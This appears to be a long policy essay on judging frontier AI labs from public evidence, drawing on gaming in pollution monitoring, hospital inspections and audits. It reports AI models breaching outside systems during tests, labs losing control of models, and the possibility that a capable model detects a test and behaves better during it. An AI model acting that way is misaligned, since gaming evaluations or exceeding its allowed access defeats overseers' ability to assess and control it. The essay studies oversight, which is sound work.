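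Publishing the formal terms has narrowed the dispute, but the minutes of one serious disagreement would help more. If they showed, for instance, that the trustees advised against dropping the pledge to pause in early 2026 and the company overruled them, outsiders would learn more about the trustees' influence than they can from the certificate.

### Did outside tests cause the gaps?

These cases show that a lab's hidden conduct can be much worse than it appears in public. They support the conclusion that passing outsiders' checks is weaker evidence about a lab than it seems. They don't show that the gaps arose because outsiders rewarded visible conduct, which the stronger version of premise 4 requires.

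Ordinary error explains part of the record. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines had internet access, and a mistake by one contractor that affected four competing labs does not look deliberate. But error explains the incidents better than the delay in finding them. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have read the test records more thoroughly, and for months nobody did. Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation to avoid inspecting places where its practice might contradict its public image, though outsiders could not tell such avoidance from simple neglect.

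Competitive pressure is the cause with the most direct evidence. OpenAI's executives cited the release date when they turned down the request for better monitoring. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. California's Attorney General likewise blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development first. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model in that hidden safety work lost out to something with a stronger reward, but the reward came from customers and investors. Ratings of published safety work hardly appear in these accounts. If competition is the main cause, abolishing the ratings would not improve security.

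OpenAI's response to the attack also suggests that writing system cards did not draw staff away from security. In August, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to a source cited in NDTV's account. These engineers had been building products. If OpenAI had neglected security because its staff were busy writing system cards, we would expect it to have moved people from that work instead.

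Outside demands may have contributed, because the incidents at Hugging Face and in Irregular's exercises all happened during evaluations, and testing models for dangerous capabilities is among the things outsiders most often ask labs to do. Outsiders can check whether a lab publishes results, but not whether it contains and monitors the model during the tests. A lab that wants to report more tests sooner therefore has a reason to put less work into containment. The visible work would then directly make the hidden conduct more dangerous, even if no one moved from one task to the other. This remains a conjecture, because labs also run hacking tests for their own purposes, and none of the people who described the pressure at OpenAI attributed it to public reporting.

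Some secrecy is legitimate. Anthropic withheld most of its test transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into. METR accepts that openness can reduce security, and that keeping a model's existence secret gives the model some protection. Security is a good reason not to publish the layout of a network, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet for more than a year about a break-in that is over, or withholding the size of the majority that can overrule a board's trustees.

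### Which cases come to light

The record is also a badly biased sample. Outsiders learn of a gap between a lab's public promises and its hidden conduct only when someone exposes it, and they rarely hear about a lab that matched or exceeded its promises, because that is not news. The cases so far became public in very different ways.

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
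|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at OpenAI | Early 2023 | July 2024 | Anonymous sources, through the press |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Pause of OpenAI's long-horizon model | By early summer 2026 | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | The victim, then OpenAI |
| Staff warnings about monitoring at OpenAI | Months before the attack | September 2026 | Reporters who saw the e-mails |
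| More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI | No dates given | November 2026 | California's Attorney General |

OpenAI appears in five of the six rows. It may be the least careful lab, but its employees have also been unusually willing to talk, a victim spoke up, and a state prosecutor demanded documents. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, so it now has more known incidents than a lab that never searched. If outsiders judge labs by the number of known incidents, they will penalize those that search and discourage others from searching. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on such matters, cautioned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Google and Meta have since added to the list, but they used the same contractor, so their cases are not independent evidence of how common such failures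 are.

Outsiders can sometimes avoid this bias by testing many companies in the same way. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million requests containing secret web links and test logins to see whether anyone would use them. Reuters' *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that links sent to MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had turned up elsewhere. Devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened one link, and others were opened even though Dragos had asked MiniMax not to store the data. MiniMax said its security system had collected the links and automatically opened some to check for threats. It also said it had deleted the links and found no evidence of leaked conversations.

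This discovery did not depend on MiniMax's candour or on a leak, and a company that passed the same test would have some evidence in its favour. But the method works only where outsiders can insert something and watch what happens to it, such as a link in a customer's request. It can't show what happens in a board meeting or in a company's internal use of its most capable model.

### What would separate the explanations

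The most useful evidence would be records of effort that outsiders can't see, from before and after a rating begins. As an invented example, suppose a new scorecard starts grading published safety documents, and the companies it covers cut the share of safety staff's time spent monitoring internal use from 30% to 20%. Over the same period, similar companies outside the scorecard cut theirs from 30% to 25%, because competition is rushing the whole industry. Competition would then account for about 5 of the 10 points, and the scorecard for at most the other 5. If both groups made equal cuts, the scorecard probably wouldn't be a cause.

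Every rating includes the largest labs, so there is no comparison group for them. Researchers could instead look at timing within a single lab. If public reporting draws effort away from hidden work, monitoring and security should suffer most in the weeks before a system card is due, and among the specialists who must contribute to it. If competition is the cause, monitoring and security should suffer before any important release, and so should the system card. The public evidence fits the second pattern somewhat better, since Stein-Perlman found that labs often failed to explain the conclusions in their test reports.

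Companies can count staff time, computing power and security budgets. OpenAI promised its safety researchers a fifth of its computing power, for example, and a monthly record of what they received would have shown within a year whether it was keeping that promise. To tell error from neglect, someone would need to know when a lab last searched its test records and who decided how often to search them. To correct for selection, every lab would have to run the same search and publish the result even if it found nothing, as Anthropic encouraged the others to do.

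Exposure may change hidden conduct, which complicates any such comparison. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that on 18 November, two days after California sued, OpenAI said it now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. If that is true, a scandal led to improvements in the kind of work that the employees had asked for without success. But outsiders have to take the statement on trust, and a single check now would not show whether the monitoring continues after public attention moves on.

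## What happened in other fields where only part of the conduct was inspected?

Researchers in other fields could make comparisons like these because they had some independent measure of what inspectors did not see. A satellite can measure a town's air when the pollution monitor is off, and a second engineer can repeat an auditor's readings. Their findings range from a slight clean-up on inspection days to a hospital where patients lost their sight.

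### When everyone knows the date of the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particle pollution and penalises counties that exceed them. Running a monitor every day costs about twice as much as running it every sixth day, so the agency lets many sites measure only one day in six. It publishes each year's monitoring calendar in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends. Pollution did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days in each cycle.

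Hardly anything except the monitoring follows a six-day cycle, and further checks also suggest that the monitoring schedule causes the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day site closed, the gap around it disappeared.

The gap varied widely. It exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. Large gaps were also more common where many people worked in wood-product manufacturing. Wood plants usually run at about 60% of capacity and can shift production between days, whereas coal power stations often run around the clock. Local governments may also have contributed to the gap. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality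 warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, but this increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings.

After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on other days. So polluters seem to have polluted less on monitored days without polluting more the rest of the time, which matches the weaker version of premise 4. The harm came from treating the monitored days as typical.

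Zou cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as another example of polluters anticipating a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised an official emissions test by its conditions rather than its date, and ran the full pollution controls during the test. When researchers measured the cars' exhaust in ordinary driving, they found far more pollution.

The closest known case to Volkswagen's at an AI company is the special Llama 4 variant that Meta entered on Chatbot Arena. A capable AI model might also detect a test and behave better during it without anyone planning it. Both the lab and outsiders would then misjudge the model, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did because they had written it.

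Keeping the inspection date secret does not entirely solve the problem. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, visits them unannounced. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. According to *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*, the patients were admitted to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans.

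Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, or about 18 fewer deaths per 10,000 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues estimated a reduction of 0.38 percentage points in these hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be very small.

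Hospital patients were more likely to survive when accreditation inspectors were visiting, even though the inspectors look at how a hospital works and do not grade it on how many of that week's patients survive the month. This counts against the view that inspection simply draws attention away from whatever inspectors do not check. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, called a visit "an enormous fire drill" and had thought the distraction might harm patients, according to Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017). But the number of preventable pressure ulcers did not change, and mortality was higher again in the weeks after the inspectors left. Staff know when inspectors are in the building, so even an unannounced visit may mainly show what they can do while someone is watching.

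### Targets that took care away from other patients

From 2001, the English National Health Service published a star rating for each of its organisations, called trusts. The rating combined about 50 targets into one score, and a few key targets, mostly about waiting times, mattered most. Managers of low-rated trusts risked public embarrassment and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined what happened to the care that the targets covered and the care that they left out.

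Reported waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. Before the star ratings, some ambulance trusts reached as few as 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By March 2003, the worst trust reached nearly 70%. That same month, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, while 10% of patients on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland had waited that long. Those three countries had no star ratings.

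The comparison with the rest of the UK suggests that the targets caused much of the improvement, but some of it was not real. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, while only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. The survey figure was up from 69% two years earlier, so patients' accounts suggest a real but much smaller improvement.

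Bevan and Hood collected many examples of how trusts met their targets. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other emergencies. Others drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations for the period when their performance counted. Hospitals also had to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

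In the most serious case, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

This is the clearest example here of the stronger version of premise 4. The hospital had a limited number of appointments, and to meet the target it shifted them from patients who did not count towards its rating to patients who did, as the multitask model predicts. It is only one hospital, but it shows that rewarding visible work can make unseen work worse. Outsiders learned of the harm because the hospital recorded clinical incidents for all its patients, not just those covered by the target.

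Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was, but in the inquiries they drew on, between 7% and 33% of organisations had done it. Nobody systematically audited trusts' self-reported figures, and Bevan and Hood suggest that this gap may have suited a government that wanted to announce success. Other researchers found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

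Some organisations don't game a target even when they can. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations itself. But Bevan and Hood fear that honest managers will start manipulating their figures too if they see rivals get better ratings that way. They have limited evidence that this happened in English trusts. If they are right, a lab's sincere concern about safety offers some protection against gaming at first, but less once the lab has lost ground to less scrupulous competitors.

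### When a company pays its own auditor

The most informative of these studies is an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the auditor's fee.

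*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed before the experiment that the third-party pollution audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking the required readings at most plants. Some auditors evidently skipped some of the readings.

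The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old rules. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
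- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not which readings it would cover.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

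Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning those auditors beforehand that they might. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for one common air pollutant, and that 73% were only just within it. In the repeat readings, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

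The new system, in which plants no longer chose and paid their auditors, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at once, and the results held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two, so the same auditors reported more honestly under the new system. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported too many plants as just under the limit.

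Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The dirtiest plants improved the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It could order a plant's electricity disconnected, and about a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. More truthful audits might not have changed what the factories did if the regulator had been unwilling to act on bad reports.

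Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so their experiment cannot show which mattered most. They have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

A company or government that runs its own monitor can shape the record more directly by switching the monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether American air monitors tended to shut down when local governments were warning the public of bad air. It examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

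### When ratings improve conduct

Ratings can also work as intended. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings that help investors choose socially responsible companies. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain, and poorly rated companies did later improve.

The other part of their prediction is less reassuring when applied to AI labs. A factory that takes an easy opportunity to cut its emissions does some good, but the easiest way for a lab to improve a poor safety rating may be to publish a document. Whether a rating changes more than appearances therefore depends partly on what raises the score most easily.

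Ratings may also influence companies they don't cover. *Rating your corporate peers* (The Society Pages, 2015) describes a study in which Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley combined environmental ratings with EPA data on toxic emissions from thousands of public companies. Companies with more rated peers were more likely to reduce their own emissions. A scorecard of the leading AI labs could plausibly affect smaller developers in the same way. But both studies concern environmental performance, which the ratings were meant to measure. The studies don't show that a company rated on its published safety work will also secure its model weights better.

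The fall in hospital deaths during inspections is better evidence that inspections can improve conduct they don't grade, because the inspectors were not grading deaths. Staff may be more careful in general when inspectors are present. Similarly, an outside team checking one set of tests at a lab might prompt engineers to look at their monitoring and access controls. A scorecard compiled from published documents is less likely to do this, because nobody visits the lab.

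### How AI labs compare

Gaming was larger under some conditions than others, and AI labs share several of the conditions that made it worse.

| Condition | What happened elsewhere | Do AI labs share it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test date is public | Air was cleaner on monitored days, with no gap where monitors ran daily | Largely. Labs choose their release dates and usually know when outsiders are testing a model |
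| The company chooses and pays the checker | Auditors in Gujarat falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings | In part. Labs hire contractors, but government institutes also test models and non-profits compile ratings |
| The company produces the record | Ambulance trusts altered their response times | Yes, for most test reports and for nearly everything about internal use |
| A bad result is costly | Air-pollution gaps were largest where counties risked breaking the limit | Only sometimes. A poor safety grade has cost labs little so far |
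| Conduct is easy to change briefly | Wood plants could shift production, while coal power stations could not do so cheaply | For some conduct. A lab can pause a risky internal use for a week, but cannot build good security in that time |
| Someone can measure the hidden outcome | Satellites, patient surveys and repeat readings exposed the gaps | Seldom |

One reason to expect less gaming from AI labs at present is that a bad result does them less harm. English managers could lose their jobs over a missed target, and factories in Gujarat could have their electricity cut off, but the leading labs have mostly put up with mediocre grades. If governments required labs to pass a fixed set of tests before releasing a model, labs would have much more to gain by gaming those tests, but also more reason to make their models safe.

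The sizes of these effects can't be used to estimate effects at AI labs, such as how far a lab's security falls short of its public image. The 1.6% gap in air pollution and the false readings in 29% of cases came from different tests with different penalties. Researchers also had hundreds of factories or hospitals to compare, while there are only a handful of frontier labs.

AI labs differ from these cases most in what outsiders can measure. A satellite can measure particles in the air whether or not the monitor on the ground is running, and an engineer can retest a chimney two weeks after an auditor. No outsider has an equivalent measure of a lab's internal deployment or board decisions, though tests like Dragos's planted links can sometimes provide a partial one.

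Researchers can document gaming only where they have an independent measure, so their findings come from the fields that are easiest to check. Without satellite readings, nobody comparing the official air-quality figures would have had reason to suspect that the unmonitored days were worse. Gaming might be more common where nobody can expose it, or less common if outsiders ask for so little evidence about hidden conduct that a lab has no need to fake any. Either way, the lack of a documented example at an AI lab is weak evidence that gaming does not happen there.

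## How can an evaluator correct a judgement using public information alone?

An evaluator with only public information can improve a judgement of a lab by changing how they read each result, how they combine the results and which criteria they choose. These corrections mainly stop the evaluator from being more confident than the evidence allows. They don't uncover hidden conduct, and each has a drawback.

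### How much a pass is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks a lab is as likely to be careful as careless, so the probability that it is careful is 0.5. Suppose also that 90% of careful labs meet some public condition, such as publishing a good frontier safety policy, and that 30% of careless labs do. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a lab is careful if it passes:

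(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Endorsements then start to depend on the condition, and careless labs learn what the evaluator looks for. If 80% of careless labs now pass, the same calculation gives 0.53, so a pass is almost useless as evidence even though careful labs behave as before.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) defines a signal as neutral if it is equally likely at every level of quality. A neutral signal should not change anyone's mind. A pass gets closer to neutral as careless labs become nearly as likely to pass as careful ones. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to a policy that a lab published before anyone rewarded such policies than to one published afterwards.

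This correction gives careful labs less credit than they deserve, and it depends on a guess about how many careless labs pass. A guess of 60% gives an answer of 0.60 and a guess of 90% gives 0.50, so an evaluator who already distrusts a company can choose a number that confirms the distrust. Publishing the assumed pass rates at least lets readers substitute their own.

Even a correct discount does not fully protect outsiders if the industry designs the test. Suppose outsiders know that only 30% of labs are careful, and they endorse any lab that is at least 50% likely to be careful. Without a test, they would endorse none. Suppose the industry then proposes a test that every careful lab passes, along with three in seven careless labs. Exactly half of the labs that pass are careful, so outsiders who reason correctly endorse all of them. That is 60% of all labs, although outsiders know that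 only 30% are careful. Economists usually illustrate this with a prosecutor who designs an investigation to win as many convictions as possible. An evaluator should therefore also ask who chose the test.

### Ranges instead of single scores

A single score does not show how much of it is guesswork. Suppose visible and hidden conduct each make up half of a lab's full score. Lab A scores 0.9 for visible conduct, and outsiders know nothing about its hidden conduct. Lab B scores 0.6 for both, and outsiders have confirmed this. On visible conduct alone, A ranks first. But A's full score could be anywhere from 0.45, if its hidden conduct scores 0, to 0.95, if it scores 1. B's full score is 0.6, so A leads only if its hidden conduct scores above 0.3.

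Reporting A's score as "0.45 to 0.95" shows readers that the ranking depends on something outsiders don't know. The evaluator then only needs to find out whether A's hidden conduct scores above 0.3, which court filings or press reports might show even if they don't reveal the exact score. The range is not a reason to prefer B, since someone who considered every hidden score from 0 to 1 equally likely would give A a 70% chance of being ahead. The 0.3 threshold depends on the weights, and would rise to about 0.47 if hidden conduct made up 70% of the full score.

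The ranges can be too wide to be useful. If every zero in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments might only reflect a lack of disclosure, Apple's true score could be anywhere from 13% to 100%, and OpenAI's anywhere from 83% to 100%. Readers who want a simple answer will probably take the midpoint, and Lab A's midpoint is 0.70, which puts it first again. Ranges also do little for a lab like B, which let outsiders confirm its mediocre conduct and got a precise but mediocre score in return. To narrow a range, the evaluator has to decide what to infer from a lab's silence.

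### What silence means

Economists have a strong argument for assuming the worst when someone discloses nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller claims "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with more would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the exact number, even when it is low.

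Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. If disclosure costs nothing and buyers can tell when he is withholding something, they adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable. His best response is to tell them everything. If this applied to AI labs, the lab with the best security would describe it, the next best would do the same to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst said nothing.

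The argument depends on strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. All three can fail for labs.

Disclosure can do harm when secrecy protects security. Suppose labs' security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing the details does a lab harm equivalent to losing 0.2 points because it helps attackers. A lab then discloses only if its score minus 0.2 is higher than the average score of the silent labs. Labs above 0.4 meet this condition, so the silent labs average 0.2. The evaluator should mark a silent lab down, but not to zero. If the harm from publishing is 0.5 or more, no lab discloses and the evaluator learns nothing from silence. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI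 Development and Deployment* points out that the information needed to prove that a company's AI work is harmless may itself compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

A lab may also be silent about a fault because it doesn't know about it. Anthropic could not have reported the break-ins by its models until it searched its test records in July 2026. Silence is weaker evidence of concealment because outsiders can't tell a lab that is hiding a fault from one that never looked for it. Never having looked may also be a failing.

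People do not reliably draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which players with private information could choose whether to reveal it, and they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. People who judge labs seldom get such feedback, so they probably interpret silence too favourably more often than too harshly.

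Evaluators should also be careful about accepting security as an excuse for secrecy. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) agree that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But they say that relying on this is risky, and cite the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a good system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security researchers who find a weakness usually report it privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. An evaluator can likewise accept a lab's silence about a weakness it is still repairing, but not about one it repaired long ago.

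An evaluator can also compare a lab's disclosures with those of its competitors. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that most competitors had described how they protect their weights, which makes it harder for another lab to argue that giving such a description would be dangerous.

If an evaluator treats a lab's silence as a bad sign, the lab may respond by publishing details it should keep secret or by offering vague assurances. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify. In his model, buyers treat a claim that the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. An evaluator should likewise give no credit for a statement that a lab "takes security seriously".

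### Minimum rules

An average lets good visible conduct compensate for bad hidden conduct. This is a mistake when a hidden failure, such as the theft of a model, can undo the visible work. The evaluator can instead give each lab the lower of its two scores. Lab B then gets 0.6, while Lab A gets somewhere between 0 and 0.9. To rank above B, A now needs a hidden-conduct score above 0.6, rather than above 0.3.

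Averages also encourage organisations to improve common activities over rare but important ones. Dranove and Jin describe research on American health plan report cards, which average the opinions of all members. An insurer therefore gains more by improving preventive services, which most members use, than by improving cancer care, which few need. Similarly, a lab could raise its average by improving documents that cover every release while neglecting the containment of a dangerous test that it runs twice a year.

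Under a minimum rule, each company in the AI Safety Index would receive its lowest domain grade instead of its average. Anthropic would fall from a C+ to a D+, OpenAI from a C to a D+ and Google DeepMind from a C to a D. These grades rest mainly on published evidence, so the rule would not reveal hidden conduct. But it would stop a B+ for sharing information from offsetting poor preparation for highly capable AI.

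Capping scores is more practical than counting every unknown as zero, which would give all the labs a zero and teach nobody anything. For example, an evaluator could give no lab more than a C until there was independent evidence about its security and internal deployment. The evaluator could still rank the labs below the cap by their visible conduct, as long as the scorecard was clear that the ranking meant this.

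A minimum rule, which grades a lab by its lowest mark, is sensitive to errors. If a scorecard has ten categories and a good lab has a 10% chance of getting an unfairly low mark in each, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one, if the errors are independent. A lab also gets no credit for improving anything except its worst category. It is therefore best to apply the rule only to the few categories where one failure would be disastrous, and to average the rest.

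### Criteria that labs cannot prepare for

A lab can prepare for a criterion only if it knows the criterion in advance. Suppose safety work covers 40 topics and a lab does well on only 10 of them. If the evaluator announces beforehand which 10 topics the scorecard will cover, the lab can concentrate on those and score 100%. If the evaluator instead draws 10 of the 40 at random after the lab has done its work, the lab can expect to score 25%, which is its actual share of topics done well. The random repeat readings in Gujarat worked the same way.

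The random draw makes the score noisier. The lab in this example would average 2.5 topics out of 10 but could easily get 1 or 4 by luck. A lab that lost its place in a ranking this way would have a legitimate complaint. Using the same topics for every lab makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the luck.

Secret criteria also give labs no guidance on how to improve, and one reason for publishing scorecards is to show labs what good conduct looks like. Dranove and Jin report theoretical work in which ratings become more informative if the only certifier in a market commits to its criteria before sellers decide how much to invest in quality. They also list unclear standards among the reasons sellers fail to disclose. An evaluator who is free to choose the criteria after seeing the evidence can also favour a friend.

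A reasonable compromise is to publish all the topics and the standard for each, and withhold only which ones will count this year. The evaluator could leave a sealed list with a third party beforehand, to show that the results did not influence the choice. Rotation works better for some questions than for others, because labs write most of the public record themselves and an evaluator cannot use it to check a topic they wrote nothing about. But an evaluator could pick five promises at random from each company's old policies and look for evidence that the company kept them. To be confident of doing well, a company would have to keep most of its promises or make fewer, so the evaluator would need to watch for companies making fewer.

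### Costly acts

Some public acts are better evidence than others because a careless lab would be reluctant to imitate them. A forum post from September 2026, which argued that outsiders were too lenient with the labs, ranked seven such acts by how hard they would be to explain without assuming good faith. Its author also estimated the chance that at least one frontier lab would do each within a year. The table lists the acts in the author's order, strongest evidence first, and adds a column on whether outsiders could confirm each one.

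| Act | Estimated chance | Could outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently support a US bill to pause AI development within three years, on condition of an international agreement | 1% | Yes |
| Devote more than 1% of training compute to bringing out models' full abilities in outside tests, with a sixfold safety margin | 5% | Only with the evaluators' help |
| Give up any right to approve what outside evaluators publish | 10% | If the evaluators confirm it |
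| Increase funding for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, more than a hundredfold | 30% | In part |
| Publish an account of an incident before a third party discovers it | 20% | Usually |
| Back a binding law that it had opposed and that hurts its business | 40% | Yes |
| Support the proposed AI Kill Switch Act | 60% | Yes |

The author puts essays, noncommittal statements and employees' assurances that "we can do better" below the level that deserves any credit.

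The ranking is useful, but a large sacrifice is good evidence only if it is larger for a careless lab than for a careful one. A hundredfold increase in funding costs both the same amount, so it mainly identifies rich companies. Giving up control over evaluators' reports is better evidence, because it seriously harms a lab only if the reports are bad. The top of the list is also debatable, because a lab that expects no international agreement gives up almost nothing by supporting a pause that depends on one, and a lab in the lead might welcome a pause that stopped its rivals from catching up.

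A public action is stronger evidence that a lab is careful when careless labs are much less likely to take it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator starts with a 0.50 probability that a lab is careful. If 40% of careful labs but only 5% of careless ones would give up control over evaluators' reports, seeing the lab do so raises that probability to 0.89. If 95% of careful labs and 90% of careless ones would publish an essay about responsibility, seeing the lab publish one raises it only to 0.51.

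Most careful labs in this example keep control over the reports, so keeping control is much weaker evidence than giving it up. A lab that keeps control still has a 0.39 chance of being careful. An evaluator who gave credit only for acts like giving up control could therefore say little about most labs. Some acts on the list may also be more common than the estimates suggest. Anthropic arguably did the fifth in July 2026, when it reported the break-ins by its models.

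### Checking old scores against later evidence

An evaluator can test a scorecard by checking it against information that becomes public later. One small test is a security problem that a shared contractor says it reported to four labs in late July 2026. The AI Safety Index, using earlier evidence, had graded Anthropic above Google DeepMind for information sharing, and Anthropic disclosed the problem before Google. But Google disclosed it after Meta, which ranked well below Google DeepMind overall. One episode isn't enough to discredit a rating, and lawyers or the details of each case could explain Google's delay. After ten such episodes, an evaluator would know whether the grades had any predictive value.

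To make such checks easier, evaluators can attach probabilities to their judgements. Suppose an evaluator gives a lab a 90% chance of keeping each of ten promises, and the lab keeps six. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a kept promise counts as 1 and a broken one as 0. Lower scores are more accurate. The evaluator's score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. They would have good reason to trust that lab's promises less next time.

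This kind of checking is slow, and a lab may have new leaders or a new policy by the time the evidence arrives. Comparing old scores with the number of known incidents would also penalise labs that disclose more of them. Events that affected several labs at once and promises with a fixed date are safer tests, because an evaluator can look for evidence of what each lab did whether or not there was a scandal.

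### When candour costs a lab marks

Many of these corrections make an evaluator harsher. If a lab loses marks for every fault it reports, it will learn to report fewer. The forum post on costly acts called for much more pressure on the labs but conceded that this might make them less transparent, especially if the pressure fell mainly on those that were already the most open.

Suppose an evaluator deducts 10 points for any fault that becomes public, and a concealed fault has a one in four chance of coming out. A lab then loses 10 points by disclosing a fault but only 2.5 on average by concealing it. A lab that discloses scores better on average only if the evaluator deducts more than 40 points for a concealed fault that comes out. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, that deduction has to exceed 100 points, which may be more than the lab has.

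Penalising concealment more heavily than the fault itself is therefore right in principle, but it works best for faults that were likely to come out anyway. The evaluator must also be able to tell concealment from ignorance or a justified delay. A better chance of exposure would help more than a larger penalty. Brundage suggests a global system that would pay whistleblowers who report false claims about AI safety, modelled partly on the US financial regulator's rewards for reporting fraud. If such a system raised the chance of exposure from one in ten to one in two, a deduction of just over 20 points would be enough. A scorecard can't fund this, but it can include how a lab treats employees who speak up.

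An evaluator can also deduct less for faults that a lab reports itself. Suppose the evaluator deducts only 2 points for a self-reported fault, and a concealed fault has a one in four chance of being exposed. The lab then loses fewer points on average by reporting, as long as the deduction for an exposed fault is more than 8 points. However, a careless lab could earn a reputation for candour by confessing to many faults. To prevent this, the evaluator could reserve the smaller deduction for faults that a lab reports promptly, and deduct the full 10 points if the same fault happens again.

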